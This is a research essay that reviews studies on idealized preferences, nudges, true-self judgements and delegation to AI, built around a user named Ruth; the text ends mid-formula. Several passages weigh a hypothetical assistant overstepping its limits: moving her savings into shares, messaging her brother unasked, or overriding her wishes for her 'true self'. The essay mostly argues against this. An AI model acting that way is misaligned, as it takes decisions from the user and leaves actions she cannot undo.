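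Vanderlind and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for such a preference. Worry may feel like preparation for the worst. Some people may stay slightly anxious because they dread a sudden change from calm to distress more than they dislike worrying. Others may prefer an emotion because it is familiar, or because they see themselves as anxious people. People can also be wrong about how useful a feeling is. The researchers therefore suggest that therapists could treat the preference itself.

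That suggestion is a problem for anyone who wants to train an assistant on endorsements. If Ruth says she wants to keep her fear of shares because it keeps her careful, her reason may be sensible or may itself be a symptom of the fear, and she would give the same answer either way. The assistant would learn more from a record of what happened when she was less careful.

Ruth's wider values may also affect the answer. *Desired Emotions Across Cultures*, by Tamir and colleagues, covered 2,328 people in eight samples from around the world. People who cared more about values such as tradition wanted more calm and less fear, while those who cared more about power wanted more anger and pride. These patterns held regardless of which emotions people already felt. *The secret to happiness* covered 2,324 people in eight countries and found that people who more often felt the emotions they wanted, including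 unpleasant ones such as hatred, tended to be happier. The study can't show whether this match made them happier, since happy people may find it easier to want the emotions they already have. But it gives an assistant no reason to assume that Ruth would be better off with fewer unpleasant emotions than she wants.

### Feeling less fear and deciding without it

Ruth might want to be less afraid of shares. She might also want the assistant to invest as if she were not afraid, even though she still is. None of the studies of traits, pills, memories or emotions included a question about this second wish.

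Fear can affect Ruth's decision in two ways. It can make a crash seem more likely than it is, which is an error, and it is also unpleasant to live with, which is not. PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty* reports research in which dread of a possible loss shaped how much risk people took, even after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and the other Big Five traits. The pleasure of looking forward to a gain was much weaker than the dread. According to Popular Science, losses that did happen hurt about twice as much as equal gains pleased. If Ruth weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, some of that weight may be an accurate forecast of how she will feel.

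Suppose that, at accurate odds and allowing for risk, shares are worth $100 a month more to Ruth than cash, but her fear makes her put the figure at $60. Suppose also that she would pay $130 a month to be spared the worry of owning them. The assistant could then treat her fear in four ways:

| What the assistant does | How it values shares against cash | What it chooses | How Ruth fares compared with cash |
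|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts her estimate and counts her worry | 60 − 130 = −70 | Cash | No change |
| Corrects her estimate and counts her worry | 100 − 130 = −30 | Cash | No change |
| Corrects her estimate and ignores her worry | 100 − 0 = 100 | Shares | $30 a month worse off |
| Helps her worry fall to $70, then counts it | 100 − 70 = 30 | Shares | $30 a month better off |

An assistant that ignores Ruth's worry chooses what she would choose if she were fearless, but she is still afraid and has to live with the choice. Railton's informed adviser would avoid this mistake by asking what would be good for Ruth as she is, in her actual position. If her fear were milder, costing her $80 a month, correcting the estimate would be enough to favour shares (100 − 80 = 20) without changing her feelings.

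Ruth could reasonably choose to have her worry ignored. She may decide that a more comfortable old age is worth some bad nights, or expect to stop worrying once she has owned shares for a year. The $130 would then overstate what the fear costs her over twenty-five years. But she would be deciding how much discomfort to accept, so she would need to know that the offer included it. The widespread wish to be less anxious can't be treated as her agreement, because people who express it want relief from anxiety, and this arrangement might make her more anxious.

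Some people want to act in spite of a fear, and an assistant that acted for them would deprive them of the chance. According to Kellogg Insight's *Take 5*, people who had been thinking about courage were more likely to choose a risky medical treatment, but no more likely to take a trivial financial bet. Wanting to be courageous affected their choices only when the stakes were high enough for them to feel brave. Ruth might well feel brave putting her savings into shares. If the assistant moved the money overnight, she would own the same shares without having done anything courageous, and would probably be just as frightened when she saw the balance.

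The evidence gives an assistant good reason to offer Ruth help with her fear, as long as she can refuse or stop. While the fear lasts, the assistant should correct any mistaken beliefs she has about the odds. It should also keep counting the fear itself as bad for her, unless she has told it not to after hearing what ignoring the fear would be like.

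## Whose judgement would people accept in place of their own?

If Ruth accepts the assistant's help with her fear, she can watch it work and stop it. If the assistant instead acts on what she would think after some correction, somebody has to judge what she would think, and she can't check the answer against her present opinions. She could leave that judgement to herself after a month's thought, to experts, to a vote or to the assistant. The most direct comparison of such options comes from surveys about public policy, so applying it to her savings takes care.

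### A vote, a debate or a long think

Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on reflection procedures, meaning specified ways of reaching a considered view. Participants said how far they agreed with seven statements about what makes a good social policy. According to the statements, a good policy is one that:

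- a representative body, such as an elected government, creates
- a team of world-class experts creates
- maximizes happiness
- most people consent to
- the participant's friends and family agree with
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- comes out of a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

Maximizing happiness is really a standard for judging policies, and somebody would still have to apply it.

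Participants rated the statements in four scenarios. The first gave no details about the society. The second described a future society in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, better educated than professors, free of material need and intent on finding the best solution. In the third, this wiser society comes to the opposite view from the participant's, and in the fourth it does so on abortion.

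The last scenario was a hard test because it concerned abortion. About 20% of participants strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think it immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of participants thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral question in the next ten years.

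Their approval of the procedures nevertheless held up fairly well. On average it rose when they imagined the wiser society, fell when that society contradicted them, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even on abortion, participants leaned towards agreeing with every statement except the one about friends and family. Democracy was the most popular procedure. Long thought was about as popular in the first scenario as in the second, perhaps because people expect it to improve anyone's values.

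People can approve of a procedure that contradicts them while expecting never to change their minds. Voters do this when they lose an election and accept the result. They obey the new law and still think it is wrong. But if the assistant bought shares with Ruth's savings because a wiser Ruth would want them, it would simply override her present preference for cash. Accepting a procedure for settling disagreements with other people is therefore weak evidence that someone would let it replace their preferences about their own life.

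### How firm the approval is

People taking surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, a tendency called acquiescence bias. In a follow-up the same year, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe reversed the order of the answers for some participants, and asked others how good the resulting policy would be instead of whether they agreed. Neither change made much difference, nor did reminding people to answer truthfully. But participants could still approve of all seven statements without having to choose between them, so some of the agreement may be politeness.

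The vast majority of participants also thought each procedure would produce results a little closer to their own view, and those who expected this more strongly approved of the procedure more. These correlations were all below 0.5, so differences in this expectation could account for less than a quarter of the variation in approval (0.5² = 0.25). The third and fourth scenarios stipulated the opposite result, which should have removed the expectation. But someone who is sure that wise people would share her view of abortion may not have taken the stipulation seriously.

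The sample was not nationally representative. The follow-up also suggests that people's answers depend on who they imagine is in charge. Approval fell when Hobbhahn and Landgrebe told participants that the decision-makers had different political or moral views from them, and when they reminded participants that people have flaws.

### When the wise deciders are machines

Approval fell much further when AIs made the decisions. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe kept the description of the wiser future society but replaced its decision-makers with "benevolent AIs" that were just as intelligent, educated and well-meaning. They conclude that people will give power to a reflection procedure as long as trustworthy humans control it. Participants may also have doubted that the AIs would be benevolent. That is a different objection, because better evidence about the AIs could resolve it.

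A later survey by the same researchers seems to point the other way. As *Aligned with who* reports, they asked 1,000 Americans how to instruct three smarter-than-human AIs: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. The instructions could be:

- whatever the company that made the AI wants
- whatever a wide range of people say they prefer
- based only on the values of the people using it
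- to do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- to consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society

The fourth of these is the kind of idealization Ruth's assistant would need. Instructions that involved reflection generally did better than those that didn't, and doing what is best for society did well for all three AIs. Leaving the choice to the company did worst. Following the users' own values was popular for every AI except the government adviser.

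*Aligned with who* notes how strange it is that participants favoured an instruction that leaves so much to the AI, when earlier participants had disliked AI decision-makers. It suggests that the earlier scenario was more alarming because AIs made every decision in it, or that the difference is noise. The questions also differed in that the later survey took the AI for granted and asked only what its instructions should be. Someone who would rather not have a superhuman assistant at all could still prefer one that thinks about consequences to one that obeys its manufacturer, without wanting it to overrule her.

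All three surveys predate the release of ChatGPT. People who have since spent years talking to chatbots might answer differently, in either direction.

### Better off as judged by themselves

Many studies of "nudges" concern people's own health and money, so they are closer to Ruth's case. A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, take this to mean helping people do what they would have done if they had put more time and energy into the choice. On that reading, Thaler and Sunstein's standard is a modest form of idealization, but someone else usually has to guess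 what the person would judge.

There is widespread support for nudges in general, according to Sunstein (2015), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, who drew partly on a nationally representative American survey. But support varies with the method. Jung and Mellers compared nudges that encourage people to think, such as information and reminders, with more automatic ones, such as a default that applies unless a person opts out. In their second study, 800 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex and income, considered both methods for each of five purposes:

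| Purpose | Supported giving information | Supported setting a default |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a basic medical plan | 88% | 57% |
| Saving for retirement | 88% | 57% |
| Paying a credit card bill in full | 82% | 41% |
| Becoming an organ donor | 82% | 39% |
| Reusing hotel towels to save water | 82% | 61% |

Participants saw the defaults as a greater threat to their autonomy than providing information. They also thought information did more to help people decide well, which surprised Jung and Mellers because earlier studies had often found defaults more effective at changing behaviour. If people prefer information partly because they overrate its effects, some might accept more defaults after learning what those effects are.

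Information was unpopular when it required surveillance. In the first study, with 250 people, only 26% supported a government website for tracking their energy use, credit card bills and health spending, and 51% opposed it. Their comments showed they did not trust the government with the data. Ruth's assistant keeps a similar record of her, though she chose to give it access.

Approval of a nudge also depends on its purpose and sponsor. In earlier research that Jung and Mellers describe, people preferred nudges that benefit the person nudged, such as help to stop smoking, to nudges that benefit society, such as those promoting recycling. Liberals opposed nudges when told the Bush administration was behind them, and conservatives did the same with the Obama administration. The participants who trusted a reflection procedure less when their political opponents ran it reacted similarly.

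### Wanting the plan but not the push

A person who prefers information to a default may simply think it works better. To rule this out, Arad and Rubinstein told students in Germany, Israel and the United States how effective each method would be (*The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, 2018). In one comparison, the government could either make restaurants list their dishes from most to least healthy or provide a phone app with nutritional information. The researchers kept the app's effectiveness fixed and varied the menus' effectiveness to see how much students would give up for the method they preferred.

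Between 50% and 66% of the students, depending on the country, chose whichever method was more effective. But 21% to 37% chose the app even when it was less effective, and almost half of those students would give up at least 12 percentage points of effectiveness for it. These figures leave out students who thought the government should do nothing about people's diets.

More students objected when the influence was hidden. Arad and Rubinstein described background music that led cafeteria customers to eat more healthily without noticing its effect. Between 55% and 67% of students preferred green labels on healthy food to the music, even if the labels were somewhat less effective. Hardly anyone disagreed with the goal of eating less unhealthy food. Students seem to have objected mainly because they disliked manipulation and worried that the government would go on to influence more controversial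 choices.

The same researchers studied a savings plan that put 8% of an employee's salary into an account for ten years unless she cancelled. One group of students could choose to join it. Others imagined that the government had required employers to enrol them, but that they could opt out.

| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join if offered the plan | 74% | 79% | 78% |
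| Would stay in if enrolled automatically | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Disliked automatic enrolment, among those who would join | 59% | 26% | 42% |

The second row gives ranges because students were asked for their opinion of the policy either before or after being asked whether they would opt out. Everyone had the same two options and could opt out freely, yet fewer people wanted the plan when the government had made it the default. Arad and Rubinstein attribute the gap to psychological reactance, a tendency to resist pressure even towards something one would otherwise choose. The choices were hypothetical, and in a real job inertia would probably keep many of the objectors enrolled.

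An assistant could therefore lose Ruth's agreement to a good plan by starting it before asking her. She might accept an offer to put next year's savings into shares, but if the assistant began doing so and told her she could cancel, she might cancel because it had not asked. Some of the students' resistance was specific to government, since those in Israel and the United States minded a nudge towards healthier food less when it came from an employer, though in Germany this made no difference. An AI company is neither a government nor an employer, and people may suspect it of having something to sell.

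### Approval from people with nothing to correct

Majority support for a correction can also hide opposition among the people it is meant for. *Free to choose or free to lose* combines a Danish opinion survey with official records of people's behaviour, and adds a survey covering nine Western democracies. In both surveys, people targeted by paternalistic policies on health and finance opposed them more than people who were not targeted. A designer might find that most people approve of steering nervous savers into shares, but that approval might come mostly from people who already own shares.

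Sainz Villalba, in *Autonomy or Delegation, Libertarianism or Paternalism*, similarly found that people wanted more freedom to make their own pension decisions if they thought their preferences were unusual or considered themselves well informed about money. The first reason is good, because a plan designed for typical savers may fit an unusual one badly. The second is good only if they are right about how much they know.

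### Advice, drafts and actions

More recent studies ask about AI systems that advise people or act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas with advice from three AI advisers. Take a parent who values caring for others above achievement and is wondering whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for her children:

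- One adviser recommends the family time because her children need her to be there.
- Another also recommends the family time, but because it leaves her free for a bigger job offer later.
- The last recommends the promotion because the money will help her care for her children.

When choosing an adviser, participants most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 10 points more than the one that matched only their decision. An idealizing assistant would often give Ruth this kind of advice, starting from what she cares about and concluding that she should act differently.

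However, Park and colleagues inferred the "matching" decision from a questionnaire about values, not from what participants wanted to do. A parent who puts care above achievement may have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the adviser that seemed to contradict her agreed with her. Others may have wanted to hear the case against their own view before deciding.

Participants became more cautious when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. Their preference shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and the decision, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

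An adviser can have a lot of influence without acting. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each faced ten of thirty decision problems and talked to an AI before making their final choices. The AI offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet on average the conversations made their choices less polarized. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice about their health, careers and relationships after twenty-minute conversations. But other research it cites found that people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

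How much people would let an AI do also depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do if it could do them completely. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.07 for personal finance and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Answers about finance were divided, with 17.0% at 4 and 18.7% at 0. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more.

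Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted it to work "autonomously" but wanted "to approve and review major changes". However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or some other control over the AI's decisions in only 8.8% of the written answers that the researchers could classify. In about two-thirds, people asked for help or collaboration, and many of them may have assumed that their approval would be required. People who wanted the AI to do none of a task did not answer this question, so the results leave out the most reluctant people.

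Wanting to hand over work is also different from wanting to be corrected. Ruth might let an assistant book her whole holiday and still be furious if it chose a different city for her own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question when an AI may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Neither Park and colleagues nor Wheeler and colleagues had an AI overrule anyone, so their results can't settle how people would react if one did.

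In practice, an assistant mostly has to decide when to ask first. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests how well AI models make that decision. Its scenarios vary in whether the user asked for the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone and whether other people will see the result. Three computer science students judged all 156 scenarios. The majority thought the AI should simply act in 69 and ask for approval in 71. They agreed only moderately on whether to act, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three students can't represent the public, but if even they disagree this much, a single rule about when to ask is unlikely to suit everyone.

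By those four features, the assistant could reorder Ruth's feed with little more than a general permission, because she can change it back and nobody else will see it. It needs her specific approval to buy shares, since selling them after a crash would not recover the loss. It should be most careful about contacting her brother. She asked it only to remind her about the conversation, and if it wrote to him for her, she could not take the message back once he had read it.

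## Is the preference a person endorses more truly theirs?

Ruth wants to put off the conversation with her brother, and she also wishes she didn't. If the assistant wrote to him anyway, its designers might say that she really wanted to talk to him, and that only dread had made her move the reminder every Sunday. They would be assuming that a preference belongs to a person more fully when she endorses it. Philosophers have argued about that assumption for half a century.

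### A desire about a desire

Frankfurt defended the assumption in his 1971 essay. His unwilling addict, unlike the wanton, wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Frankfurt argued that this makes the desire to abstain "more truly his own" and distances him from the craving, so if he gives in, he can truthfully say the craving overpowered him.

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the addict's craving can be alien to him, so could his wish to be rid of it, and Frankfurt had not explained why that wish should settle the conflict. A third-order desire that endorsed the second would raise the same question. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively, but Watson thought this arbitrary. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, considers some of the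 dilemmas in Frankfurt's essay self-imposed. This one arguably is, because it arises only if a desire gets its authority from its place in the series.

Ruth's wish to be less drawn to furious stories may come from noticing how they affect her evenings or from hearing a colleague sneer at people who read them. It is a second-order preference either way, so the assistant can't tell from that alone whether to trust it.

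Watson instead looked at what a person values, meaning what she judges worth doing. A worn-out parent may feel an urge to scream at her child without seeing anything good in screaming. Her judgement is about how to treat the child, not about her own desires, so it doesn't start a series of higher desires. But people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, as Watson later conceded, and it would be odd to say those actions aren't fully theirs.

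Frankfurt replied in 1987 with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but he has a good reason to stop once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Frankfurt argued that a commitment is decisive when a person makes it with that kind of confidence. In 1992 he added that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change how things stand. Nothing further has to endorse this satisfaction, because it is not another desire.

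This stops the regress, but a person can also have no inclination to change because she is exhausted, has given up hope, or has been skilfully manipulated. The comparison with arithmetic is more useful to an assistant because it suggests finding out whether Ruth still endorses the preference when she goes over it again.

### What observers call the true self

In the standard examples, the desire a person endorses is also the one most readers approve of. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) separates endorsement from readers' approval by reversing the addict's case. Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. By Frankfurt's reasoning, her aversion is a force alien to her. But according to Knobe, people tend to see it as part of her true self, just as they see an addict's wish to quit as part of the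 addict's true self.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Newman, Bloom and Knobe in which a man's beliefs and feelings conflict. In one version, he feels a strong distaste for homosexual behaviour but concludes on reflection that it is perfectly acceptable. In the other, he has a strong desire to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Participants said whether his belief was part of his true self.

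Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of his true self and the condemning belief was not. Conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have said the belief was part of it in both versions, and if they identified it with feeling, in neither.

A further experiment, with 54 undergraduates, stated the second-order desire outright. Jim believes in racial equality, but sometimes feels and acts on a pull towards discrimination. In the other version, he believes in discrimination and feels a pull towards equality. In both, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull. Participants then rated four statements about the pull from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more agreement:

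| Statement | Pull towards equality | Pull towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

Participants understood the stories, since they agreed in both versions that the pull came more from Jim's feelings than from his beliefs. But they were more willing to call the pull one of his values when they approved of it, even though he rejected it in both versions. Their opinions about his true self statistically accounted for this difference.

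Newman and colleagues found the same pattern in judgements about weakness of will. In one of their scenarios, an assassin breaks a resolution. He either resolves to quit and then kills again for the money, or resolves to carry on and then gives in to the feeling that killing is wrong. The study's 139 participants read about the assassin or a robber and rated, on a nine-point scale, how much they agreed that the lapse showed weakness of will. The average rating was 5.73 when the lapse led to the crime and 2.74 when it led away from it.

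Observers also discount a person's satisfaction with her life when they disapprove of how she lives. Participants read about Maria, who feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied whenever she thinks about her life. Some read that she spends it caring for her children, and others that she chases celebrities and neglects her old friends. Across four pairs of stories like this, people thought the character with the worse life was less happy. They were also more inclined to believe that, deep down, she felt differently about her life from how she felt on the surface, even though she clearly endorsed it.

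### How firm the finding is

The original studies were small, but the main pattern has held up. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the 2014 experiments with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the person's true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad changes and 1.46 of four neutral ones.

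People tend to believe that the true self is good, but not always. Participants still traced more than half of the bad changes to the true self. In one of the eight moral stories, about a boss, they traced the change to his true self more often when he became worse (233 people) than when he improved (180).

The second experiment concerned changes towards liberal or conservative values. When rating how much each change came from the true self, liberals gave the liberal changes 6.11 out of 9 and the conservative ones 4.89. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63. The effect was much larger than in the original study. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the experiment in which belief and feeling conflict, so there is less evidence for that result.

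Even people with a low opinion of humanity think this way. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues) measured how misanthropic 280 Americans were. Those with the most negative views of other people still rated moral improvements as truer to a person's deepest self than moral declines (5.92 against 4.10 out of 9). A second study found the same pattern in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. The samples outside the United States came from universities, so those results may apply more to students than to the general population.

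Knobe also describes a case in which neither desire is good or bad. A student longs to concentrate on one subject, but always concludes on reflection that she should study another. He reports that most people see the longing as more truly hers. If so, people don't always side with reflection even when neither desire is good or bad, contrary to what Frankfurt's theory would lead one to expect. But Knobe gives no figures for this case, and people might judge other choices differently.

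This evidence is about how people use the idea of a true self, and they could be using it badly, so Frankfurt might still be right that endorsement makes a desire one's own. But anyone idealizing another person's preferences has to guess what that person would want after a correction, and is likely to use the idea in the same way when guessing.

### Inserting one's own values

Two designers could read Ruth's record and sincerely disagree about what she truly wants because their own values differ. One thinks anger at injustice keeps citizens alert, and sees her late-night clicks as the real Ruth, no longer restrained by good manners. The other thinks outrage is a vice, and sees the real Ruth in her careful reading at breakfast.

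The word "impulse" carries a similar risk. If people call a lapse weakness mainly when it has a bad result, a designer told to discount impulses may discount only the ones he dislikes. If Ruth had resolved not to get involved in her mother's care, but offered to help one night in a rush of feeling, the designer might not consider her offer an impulse.

The participants in these experiments judged strangers in short stories, and nobody had to act on the result. A designer with years of data about one person might do better. De Freitas and colleagues also found that more misanthropic people were more likely to predict that someone who had reformed would relapse, but viewed his true self the same way everyone else did. Predictions can therefore rest on different beliefs from judgements about the true self, and this difference could help designers. If they predict what Ruth will say when the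 assistant asks her, they can find out they were wrong and learn from it, but no answer of hers would refute a claim about who she is deep down.

### Could one informed self compare two lives?

Idealization methods that rely on full information are supposed to avoid this problem by letting the facts determine what the person would prefer. But the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that the fully informed person might not exist.

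Ruth could move in with her mother, or keep her own flat and pay for care. To say which life is better for her, a fully informed Ruth would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that nobody can hold all such knowledge at once, because what some lives are like depends on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who had tried a hundred modern careers could not find out what life is like for an Amish farmer who has known nothing else. If Ruth tried the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have to recover all the memories at the end, and the many conflicting outlooks might not combine into a single verdict.

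Rosati worried about whose verdict it would be. Facts affect people differently depending on their temperament, so the theorist has to decide which of Ruth's traits to hold fixed while she learns. Learning what every possible life is like would also change her enormously, and she might reasonably ask why the resulting person's preferences should count as hers.

Railton's informed adviser deals with part of this, because she doesn't need to want the same life for herself. But she still has to compare the lives open to Ruth, so Sobel's difficulty remains.

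A better reply is that most corrections don't need full information. Ron can learn that his belief about his pneumonia medicine is false without living two lives, and he would still be recognizably himself. The same is true of Ruth learning what inflation does to cash. The objections grow stronger as the correction gets larger, and they are very strong for Ruth's choice about her mother. The assistant could put Ruth in touch with people who have made each choice, or help her arrange a trial month, but it could not reasonably claim to have calculated what she would prefer after living both lives.

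### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists usually find a mistake in someone's reasoning and try to work out what she would have chosen without it, which is a more modest standard than omniscience. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a strange picture of human beings, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell. Removing the errors is supposed to reveal what the inner agent wanted.

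In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, the arrangement of the food affects what people take. A customer might want cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, she might want whichever she sees first. She has made no error about either dessert, so there may be nothing to correct and no underlying preference that is independent of the arrangement.

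Many subjects in the experiments on choice axioms left their conflicts unresolved, which gives this criticism some support. If each subject had a consistent agent inside, we might expect more of them to have recognized its preferences immediately.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together, and argues that the structural kind can explain the idea behind purification. On this view, if Ruth wants the medicine that will cure her but asks for one that won't, her own attitudes give her a reason to change the request, so her purified preference doesn't have to be hidden anywhere in her mind.

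Structural rationality is less helpful when several repairs fit equally well, as with Francene's circular preferences among holiday cities. Until she decides which preference to give up, there may be no fact about what she prefers after purification. A preference can also depend on context without being mistaken. Ruth may want to read different things on a train and in bed, and an assistant that insisted on one ranking for both would remove a difference she intended.

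### Different reflections, different answers

Even if all these problems were solved and Ruth could reflect for as long as she liked, her conclusions might still depend on how she reflected. After a year of reading alone, she might decide that she owes her mother far more than she has given. After a year of arguing with friends who had worn themselves out as carers, she might decide the opposite, even if she had true information and thought honestly in both cases.

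The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presses this point in *On the limits of idealized values* against what he calls "idealizing subjectivism", the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He had long been inclined to accept this view, but came to think it faces three connected problems. If different idealization procedures give different results, the view doesn't settle what you should value. Asking your idealized self to choose the procedure is circular, because you must already have chosen one to know who your idealized self is. And waiting to discover what you would come to value is a kind of passivity, since at some point you have to decide what sort of person to be.

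One reply is to hope that solitary thought, debate and long experience would all lead Ruth to the same view, in which case it would hardly matter which she used. They may well do so on some questions, such as whether she should know the terms of her mother's lease. Nobody has shown that they do on harder ones, and participants in the surveys of reflection procedures never had to say which procedure should take priority when two led to different views.

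Carlsmith's conclusion allows for the modest corrections. If you already value something, you can be wrong about how to get it, and someone can point that out without any theory of your ideal self. You can also decide how much authority to give the result of a procedure. Ruth might agree to be bound by what she concludes after a month's thought about her savings, but treat what she concludes after a month's thought about her brother as only advice. The procedure would have authority because she gave it some, so the assistant would need to ask her how much.

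### When an endorsement deserves weight

How much an endorsement should count therefore depends more on how the person came to hold it than on its being a second-order preference. Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, work out conditions for a closely related case. In a German survey, 84% of people viewed organ donation positively, but only 36% had a donor card. A government might conclude that most Germans truly want to be donors and make donation the default.

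Write D for becoming a potential donor and ND for not becoming one. Most people state one preference and reveal the other:

stated: D ≻_s ND

revealed, when people must opt in: ND ≻_r D

The default gives people what they themselves want only if their true preference is D ≻_t ND, and neither line establishes that. A person who has always avoided thinking about her death may have no settled preference at all. Beraldo and Karpus set three requirements:

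- The preference exists, favours one option over the other and is reasonably stable.
- It takes everything into account that matters to the person. Alice wants to save lives but also has a religious objection to donating, so her wish to save lives doesn't show what she wants overall.
- She had the preference before the intervention it is meant to justify.

The last requirement rules out a common way of defending defaults. If people stay registered as donors only because they take the default as an expert's recommendation, the policy has created the preference that is supposed to justify it. This objection doesn't apply to people who already wanted to donate but hadn't filled in the form.

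This requirement allows Ruth to learn, even if she ends up with a preference she did not have before, because she can endorse a correction without knowing its result. If she asks to see the inflation figures in January, she has already endorsed being informed, whether or not they lead her to want shares in February. An assistant that first makes her fonder of outrage and then asks for her approval did not have her permission to make that change.

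The philosophical objections suggest two more conditions. She should be informed about the relevant facts and about what the correction would do to her, and she should be able to refuse without pressure or penalty. Three things Ruth might say to the assistant fare very differently:

| Condition | "Ignore my late-night clicks" | "Keep my savings in cash" | "I'm glad you wrote to my brother" |
|---|---|---|---|
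| Settled | Yes, if she still says so on other mornings | Yes; she has felt this way for years | Unclear; she wanted the talk, but had never considered a message |
| All things considered | Only if she has allowed for the stories she enjoys | Yes, if she has weighed her sleep against her pension | Perhaps not; relief may be hiding resentment |
| Informed | Yes, once she has seen a month's record | Not until she knows what inflation does to cash | Yes; she knows how it turned out |
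| Free to refuse | Yes, if the feed works as before when she says no | Yes, unless the assistant nags her | No; the message has gone |
| Came first | Yes | Yes | No |

The assistant can act on the first of these after a short conversation. The third can't justify the message, though it is some evidence about what she might agree to next time. With her savings, the assistant can supply the missing condition by showing her the figures, and it should leave the money where it is in the meantime. A refusal should generally need less scrutiny than an approval, because an approval lets someone else change her life while a refusal usually leaves her free to reconsider.

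Somebody still has to judge whether Ruth is informed, and the true-self experiments suggest how that judgment could go wrong. A designer who favours shares may think that if she still wants cash, she can't have understood the figures. He could guard against this by deciding, before he knows her answer, which facts she needs. If he would have accepted her choosing shares after ten minutes with the inflation figures, he should also accept her choosing cash after the same ten minutes.

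## How stable are people's considered preferences?

An endorsement that Ruth would withdraw next week is a poor reason to change her news feed, let alone her savings. The obvious check is to ask her again. Researchers have mostly repeated questions about ordinary judgements, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, rather than questions about whether people approve of corrections to their own preferences. Their results show how much people's answers vary when they think about a serious question, but endorsements may vary more or less.

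### The same patients, days apart

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, their dependent children, their past violent crimes and their time on the waiting list. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time so that people would not recognize the pairs. They analysed the answers of the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

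Response stability measures how often a person gives her usual answer to a repeated question:

response stability = times she gave her most frequent answer / times she saw the question

The score is the share of times a participant gave their more frequent answer to a pair, so with two possible answers it runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times would score 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

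These figures slightly overstate how consistent the participants were, because the measure counts whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one. Someone who saw a pair six times and chose by coin toss each time would still score about 0.66 on average.

People were steadiest on pairs where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. To measure difficulty for each person separately, Keswani and colleagues used her answers to the other pairs to estimate how much weight she gave each feature:

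difficulty = −|Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)|

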